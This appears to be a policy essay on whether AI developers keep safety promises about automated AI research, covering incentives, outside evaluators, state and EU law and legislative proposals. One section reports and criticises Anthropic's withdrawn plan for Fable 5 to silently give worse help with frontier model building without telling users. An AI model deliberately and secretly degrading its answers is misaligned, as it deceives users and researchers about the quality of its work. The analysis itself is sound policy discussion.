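Suppose A breaks the agreement, B finds out after a fraction *f* of the 60 days, and B then goes ahead too. A earns 14*f* + 6(1 − *f*). If *f* is below one half, that is less than the 10 A would have earned by keeping the agreement. B therefore needs to find out within 30 days, or within a week if the delay lasted only 14 days. Evaluators who work inside the company every day might be fast enough, but outside evaluators who visit once a quarter would be too slow.

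A law can achieve the same result with a penalty. Going ahead is worth an extra $4 billion to each company, so the average penalty has to exceed $4 billion. If an offender had a 50% chance of escaping punishment, the fine would have to exceed $8 billion. A fine of a few million dollars would be too small to deter a company.

A third company that ignores the rule makes restraint less attractive, but restraint can still be worthwhile. Suppose the outsider takes *x* billion dollars of business from each company that holds back and adds $2 billion of danger. Two companies that hold back then earn 8 − *x* billion dollars each. If all three went ahead, each would earn $4 billion, because each would bear the danger from three companies. The two are therefore better off holding back together as long as *x* is less than 4. A rule that covers only American developers can be worthwhile for them if foreign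 rivals would take little of their business, but it can fail if those rivals would take a lot.

Anthropic's position broadly follows this logic. Mowshowitz inferred from the October prospectus that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry. A month later, Anthropic announced the waiting period and the training delay, which went further than the example would predict for a company acting alone.

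### Incentives that favour safety

Some commercial pressures give AI companies a reason to be careful. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic tells investors its mission helps it recruit talented staff. The company also warns them that straying from the mission under competitive pressure could damage the culture behind its success. Amodei's Race to the Top also relies on commercial incentives to be careful.

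Automated research could weaken the pressure that recruitment puts on companies. Researchers have influence because they are scarce and can leave. If AI does most of the work, a company can lose a few dozen unhappy researchers and carry on. The pressure may therefore be weakest after a company crosses the threshold for automated research, when the safeguards matter most.

Customers punish failures that affect them. A bank doesn't want an agent that deletes its records, and without a long contract it can switch to another supplier. OpenAI had both safety and business reasons to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But customers can't tell whether a person read the experiments behind the next model, and they have little reason to care. Commercial pressure therefore improves the safety of products more than the safety of internal research.

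AI companies could also face lawsuits over their internal research. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people may sue it over harm its models cause, and that insurers may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to Pravda.Ru's *Anthropic S-1 Warns of AI Existential Risks and Shutdown Resistance*. A company that can't insure against such a loss has a stronger reason to prevent it.

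Even so, a company can't lose more than it owns. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and an accident caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most 15% of the cost. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a good reason to prevent an ordinary data breach, because it could pay for all the damage. The threat becomes a weaker deterrent as the damage grows beyond what the developer could pay, and it is no deterrent against a disaster that would leave no courts to hear the case.

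Investors have their own reason to fear an accident, because one serious incident could lead a government to shut down a product or halt a training run. Anthropic devotes about 80 pages of its prospectus to risks, but Mowshowitz thinks it still plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds like a normal company.

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the waiting period and the delay to pretraining. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The company had already disclosed in October that there would be a delay of more than a month, so that part of the news was old. Amodei also proposed rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors, which investors might have welcomed for reasons unrelated to safety. Others may have been relieved that the delay was not longer. The company's value also moves a great deal for other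 reasons. In October some investors cut their estimates of it from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. An analyst would at least have to compare the rise with the movement of other AI companies' shares to learn anything from it, and would still not know which announcement had caused it.

### The limits on Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to slow automated research in a way that cost it very little. It announced in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Fable would deliberately give less effective help with building frontier language models. According to the passage Willison quotes, the limits covered requests about pretraining pipelines, the software that spreads a training run over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic said it set the limits because recent models were able "to accelerate their own development". Its terms of service already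 forbade customers to build competing models with Claude.

Anthropic planned to apply the limits without notifying users, whereas users can tell when Fable refuses a dangerous question about biology. It would weaken the answers by rewriting the user's request, steering the activity inside the network, or making small changes to the model's parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

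A reasonable argument for some limit of this kind is that Anthropic can monitor its own researchers but cannot supervise a stranger's training run, and a careless developer with a very strong model could do a lot of harm. Keeping the limit secret also makes it harder to get around, but it means that a customer who gets a bad result can't tell whether the model made a mistake or Anthropic caused it deliberately. That doubt could affect people far beyond the 0.03%, since any machine learning engineer might wonder whether they were included. Researchers outside the company, some of whom study how to make training safer, would also have received worse help.

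Willison disliked a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to hold back research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Many other researchers were angry, and Anthropic soon withdrew the policy.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objected that the limits applied to the wrong people. He argued that Anthropic had the top-ranked model and would keep using it for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's power over it would grow. He proposed instead that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else has access to it. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather open it to as many people as possible, but he argued that a company that says it wants a slowdown should start with its own use of its best model.

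He claimed that under this rule the frontier would not advance "by definition", which is mistaken. The leader could still improve its models with older tools, and its rivals could use the best model to overtake it. Suppose that company A scores 100 on an index and company B scores 95. Every six months, the leader gains 4 points because it can't use its best model, and the other company gains 6. After 18 months, B leads by 113 to 112. The frontier has moved 13 points, compared with 18 if A had been free to use its best model and gained 6 points each time.

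The rule also shrinks the reward for winning, which is $6 billion in the two-company example. If a company can't use the best model to help build the next one, its lead stops compounding, and companies have less reason to cut corners to get ahead.

The restriction also gives companies a new reason to keep their strongest models out of the public rankings, as Anthropic did with the internal model it didn't plan to release. A company could avoid the restriction this way, so someone would have to test models that only their developers can see. Giving everyone else access to the best model would also give it to careless developers, which is the danger Anthropic said it was trying to avoid.

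Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is in effect a short version of Howard's rule, because it restricts only the company's own use of its new model. Nobody has shown that Howard influenced the decision. Still, between June and November Anthropic moved from limiting other people's research to limiting its own. The later limit is better evidence of good faith because the company bears the burden.

### Which promises are likely to last

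If incentives were all that mattered, developers would keep the promises that help them compete. These include better security, which protects trade secrets from rivals as well as models from hostile states, and fixing faults that customers would notice. Publishing risk reports does a company fairly little harm as long as it can redact the sensitive parts. Admitting outside evaluators became much easier for Anthropic once OpenAI promised to do the same.

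Promises that use up scarce computing power or research time are more fragile, especially when outsiders can't check whether a company has kept them. A developer can let the share of its chips used for safety shrink, or let human approval become a formality, without announcing it. Promises of long delays are the most fragile. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before ever having to act on it, and OpenAI's promise to halt still has its exception for careless rivals.

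The record of 2026 does not fit this prediction perfectly. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delay to its next model were both costly, and neither company waited for its rivals to agree. Each company's leaders gave some weight to danger, even though competitors would not have compensated them for doing so. But both delays lasted only weeks or months, and both companies were strong enough to afford them. Neither has yet held back for long while a rival was pulling ahead. Anthropic will find a 14-day wait hardest to keep to in a quarter when it is losing customers.

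## What can hold a developer to its promise

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own safety policies and can rewrite them. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company had to publish each new version before it took effect and log the differences. This procedure lets outsiders see when the company weakens its policy, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. Anthropic also gives its staff an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but the channel is internal.

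Some designers of these policies hoped governments would eventually enforce them. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky described promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. He saw voluntary promises partly as prototypes for regulation.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

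An earlier promise gives some idea of how long a voluntary commitment can last. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over that period.

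Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%.

Even so, an outsider would have struggled to prove a breach. OpenAI had not said how much computing power the team would get each year, so it could have provided very little at first and still claimed to be on schedule. The pledge also covered a fixed amount, which became a smaller share of the company's total computing power as OpenAI grew. If that total tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the total two years later.

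The public learned what had happened because people left OpenAI and talked about it. This was risky, because OpenAI used its exit agreements at the time to threaten former staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after reporters exposed it.

### The outside checks in place

A useful check on automated research has to cover models that only the company's staff use and address the research itself. Someone outside the company also has to be able to see a breach, and a breach has to have consequences. The table compares the main checks as of early December 2026.

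| Check | Models used only internally | Automated research | Who can see a breach | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, if they choose to study it | Six METR employees, who can publish with redactions | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Left to each company | Left to each company | Evaluators the company chooses | None in law |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only through the catastrophes it might cause | State officials, and staff who report it | Up to $1 million per violation |
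| EU AI Act and code of practice | Mainly models the developer also sells | Yes, as a source of loss of control | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue; limits on selling the model |
| Investor-protection law | Yes, if it matters to investors | Yes, if it matters to investors | Investors, regulators and courts | Damages or penalties for misleading statements |

### Evaluators inside the company

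Embedded evaluators are best placed to notice a broken promise early. In September Amodei promised to give a team of them ongoing access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would report incidents, check whether the company follows its stated practices, and assess training processes as well as finished models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

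The companies then had to negotiate what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But both companies still wanted strict control over publication on 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

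Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR this access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

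Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

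Zvi complains that none of this amounts to the access an employee has. The ban on seeing model architecture supports his complaint and matters particularly for automated research. If Claude designed part of its successor's architecture, an evaluator might need to see the design to judge how much Claude had contributed and whether people understood the result.

Six evaluators also cannot see much of Anthropic's work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, or 5,000 for each evaluator. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that bank examiners work in rotating teams with decades of established procedure, while six researchers will spend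 most of their time keeping up with the documents. The evaluators could still catch a broken promise about a large training run, because there are few such runs to check.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. NDTV reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but accepts free access to models. The larger problem is that the developer decides which evaluators get access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

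METR and Redwood Research acknowledged this pressure after investigating the Hugging Face attack. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgment in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stood by their findings. They also praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. A planned two days at OpenAI had become six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for evaluators to have control of their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

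Access can still reveal what a developer leaves out of its public statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. The private version of the report added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The public learned of the difference from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, according to ETV Bharat, but it is the best public example of what deep access can uncover. METR could publish the discrepancy, but it could not make Anthropic correct the report or stop any research.

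### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September, extends the idea of outside evaluation to more companies. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the one-page text doesn't explain how reviews should work, according to Reuters. A company could apparently satisfy that measure by hiring an evaluator to test finished products, without ever mentioning automated research.

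Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatures still have some value, because a company that later turns evaluators away will have to explain why. InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. His point is strongest for automated research, because one careless developer could lose control of a model no matter what the other signatories did.

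### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some promises into legal duties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

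SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't treat the automation of research as a danger in itself, so a company whose research doubled in speed would have no new duties under the law unless its own framework created them.

Only California's attorney general can seek the fines, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A finding that it had broken the law could still harm it far more through lost trust, and a lawsuit could expose internal records.

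SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because ambiguous wording helps them when they are accused of not following one. In an early dispute in February 2026, the watchdog group Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for a model with High cybersecurity capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

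New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 is a third transparency measure. Anthropic backed all three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. These transparency laws can expose a bad plan, but they generally don't stop the developer from carrying it out.

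### Why Anthropic has two safety documents

SB 53 makes a company liable if it doesn't follow its framework, so the company has to choose carefully what to put in it. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic keeps a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it also uses for New York's law and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary.

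The two documents only partly overlap. When Anthropic published the compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework covered cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. That list matches the dangers in SB 53 and does not include automated research as a separate category. The threshold for automated research, the recommendations for the whole industry and the promises to delay are in the voluntary policy. Anthropic said that policy would set out what it considers best practice, even where this goes beyond or differs from the law.

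Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping a separate policy, which lets it aim for security it doesn't yet know how to achieve. If it could be fined for missing any goal, a cautious lawyer would remove the ambitious ones. But this means its most important promises about automated research are probably outside the document California can enforce. Zvi takes the two documents as proof that Anthropic will write one version for the law and another "for real".

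California might still be able to act on some claims about the voluntary policy, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. If Anthropic claimed to have installed a safeguard that did not exist, the claim could be illegal wherever it appeared, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. But SB 53 holds a company only to its current promises, so Anthropic could openly drop the safeguard. A developer may even weaken its compliance framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

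### European law

The EU AI Act has much larger penalties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue at the rate Anthropic reached in the third quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also demand information, test a model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

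The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, published in July 2025, comes closer than any American law to naming the danger from automated research. Developers that sign it must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as one possible cause. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

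The Act is weakest on models used only inside the company that developed them, because it applies to models that a developer places on the European market. If a developer intends to sell a model there, its duties can begin during training, but a model that never leaves the company may not count as placed on the market. The Act's preamble exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights aren't affected. A regulator could argue that a model that builds next year's product is essential to that product, and the developer could reply that customers never use the model. The question is practical because in August Anthropic had an internal model that it did not plan to release.

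Even where the law applies, the public may not see a breach, because developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and may publish only summaries.

### What Anthropic owes its investors

Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq in November gave many more people a legal interest in whether its statements are true. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement that would matter to investors, or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, including those in essays and risk reports, investors generally have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them.

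This may help to explain why Anthropic amended its prospectus to admit that it had already failed to notice an acceleration in time. In cases against Alphabet and Facebook, American appeals courts let investors sue over warnings that something might happen when it already had. Whatever Anthropic's reason, investor law gives companies an incentive to make such corrections, and through this one the public learned about an internal matter that no safety law had forced Anthropic to disclose.

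Investor law can penalize a company for deceiving investors, but it is much less useful for making the company keep its promises. Suppose Anthropic told investors that it always waited 14 days before using a new model for capability research, but its researchers were starting on the third day. If the truth came out and the shares fell from $100 to $90 as a result, investors might recover $10 a share. If Anthropic had instead announced that it was abolishing the wait, they would have no claim for deception, even though the research would be just as risky.

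A listed company also has no general duty to disclose everything investors would like to know, and can often stay silent as long as its silence doesn't make something else it has said misleading. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on vague aspirations, so a promise to develop AI "responsibly" is much safer for a company than a promise to wait 14 days. *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic repeatedly warned investors it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Such warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim that a company's caution, or lack of it, surprised them.

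Insiders can make this check much stronger. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the money collected to people whose information leads to large penalties. An employee who knew that a company was lying about its safeguards would therefore have somewhere to report it and a strong reason to do so.

### What Amodei would put into law

Until this year Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws. In June Amodei called for compulsory outside testing in four areas of risk, including automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The Decoder reports that the proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

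His November proposals cover more of a developer's internal work. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when it starts training the model, when it starts using it internally, and when it releases it. It would also have to disclose serious incidents that its models cause. A government agency or a licensed third party would test and audit the models.

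Under this plan, the authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, or if it passed a set level of capability without safeguards to match. Developers would have to accept embedded evaluators and wait for a set period before using a new model to improve the next. A developer whose safeguards fell short could no longer resolve the problem by rewriting its own policy.

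Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. In a passage Zvi quotes, he also insists that a company that follows the rules should still be liable, in proportion to its fault, for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. This would matter if a company passed every required test but ignored a danger its own staff had noticed. Amodei does not think lawsuits are enough by themselves, and they are a weak deterrent against the worst disasters.

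### Would a weak report be enough?

Zvi supports most of these proposals but doubts that they would constrain developers. He finds Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports valuable partly because they contain embarrassing admissions. But a company could meet the formal requirements with a report that reveals nothing. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily do this, and so could Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

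Anthropic's February risk report is a good test of the objection. The report was detailed and voluntary, but METR (2026) found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic would have complied with a law that only required a report. Under a stricter law, an agency could have rejected the report and barred Anthropic from using the model for internal research until it produced better evidence. Amodei's plan would give the authorities the power to do this, but he doesn't say in his outline that a weak report would be sufficient reason to use it.

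Whether a developer can be held to its promise could depend on who has the burden of proof. If officials have to show that a model is unacceptably dangerous, a vague report helps the developer because it gives them little evidence. The same report counts against the developer if it has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Putting the burden on developers would stop some safe models, since much of the evidence is ambiguous, but it would give every company a reason to do better tests.

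Even a strict agency would have trouble predicting a model's dangers, so Westover and Sheffield warn in Common Dreams that official approval could become "safety-washing". An agency could reduce this risk by stating what its tests cannot detect and refusing approval when the gaps are too large, but it would be under heavy pressure not to do either.

### Rival proposals

OpenAI would leave developers more freedom. In September it proposed international standards that would measure progress towards self-improvement, and so would address automated research more directly than any current American law. But the standards would bind companies only where governments wrote them into law, and OpenAI, unlike Amodei, did not want compulsory testing. Its November proposal does not specify who could stop a company that failed to demonstrate sufficient safeguards.

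The two companies agree more about evaluators. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators should control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, while developers protect sensitive information. A developer can call a great deal of information sensitive, so a law would need someone other than the developer to settle disputes over redactions. Neither company has proposed this in any detail.

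Proposals in Congress range from very weak to very strong. The industry draft that Anthropic supported in October required catastrophic harm to be imminent before the government could block a model. That condition is poorly suited to automated research, because a flaw could pass through several generations of models before any harm was imminent. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require developers to submit advanced systems to government testing before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It is tougher than the state laws, but it defines deployment as giving people outside the company access, so a developer could use a model to build its successor before the requirement applied. The bill by Sanders and Casar would stop advanced training until new rules were in place.

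Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which should improve the chances of a strong bill. They would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and he has warned that strict rules would slow American progress. State laws are therefore likely to remain the main legal check for some time. A federal bill that overrode them without giving an agency the power to block internal use could leave developers with fewer constraints than they have today.
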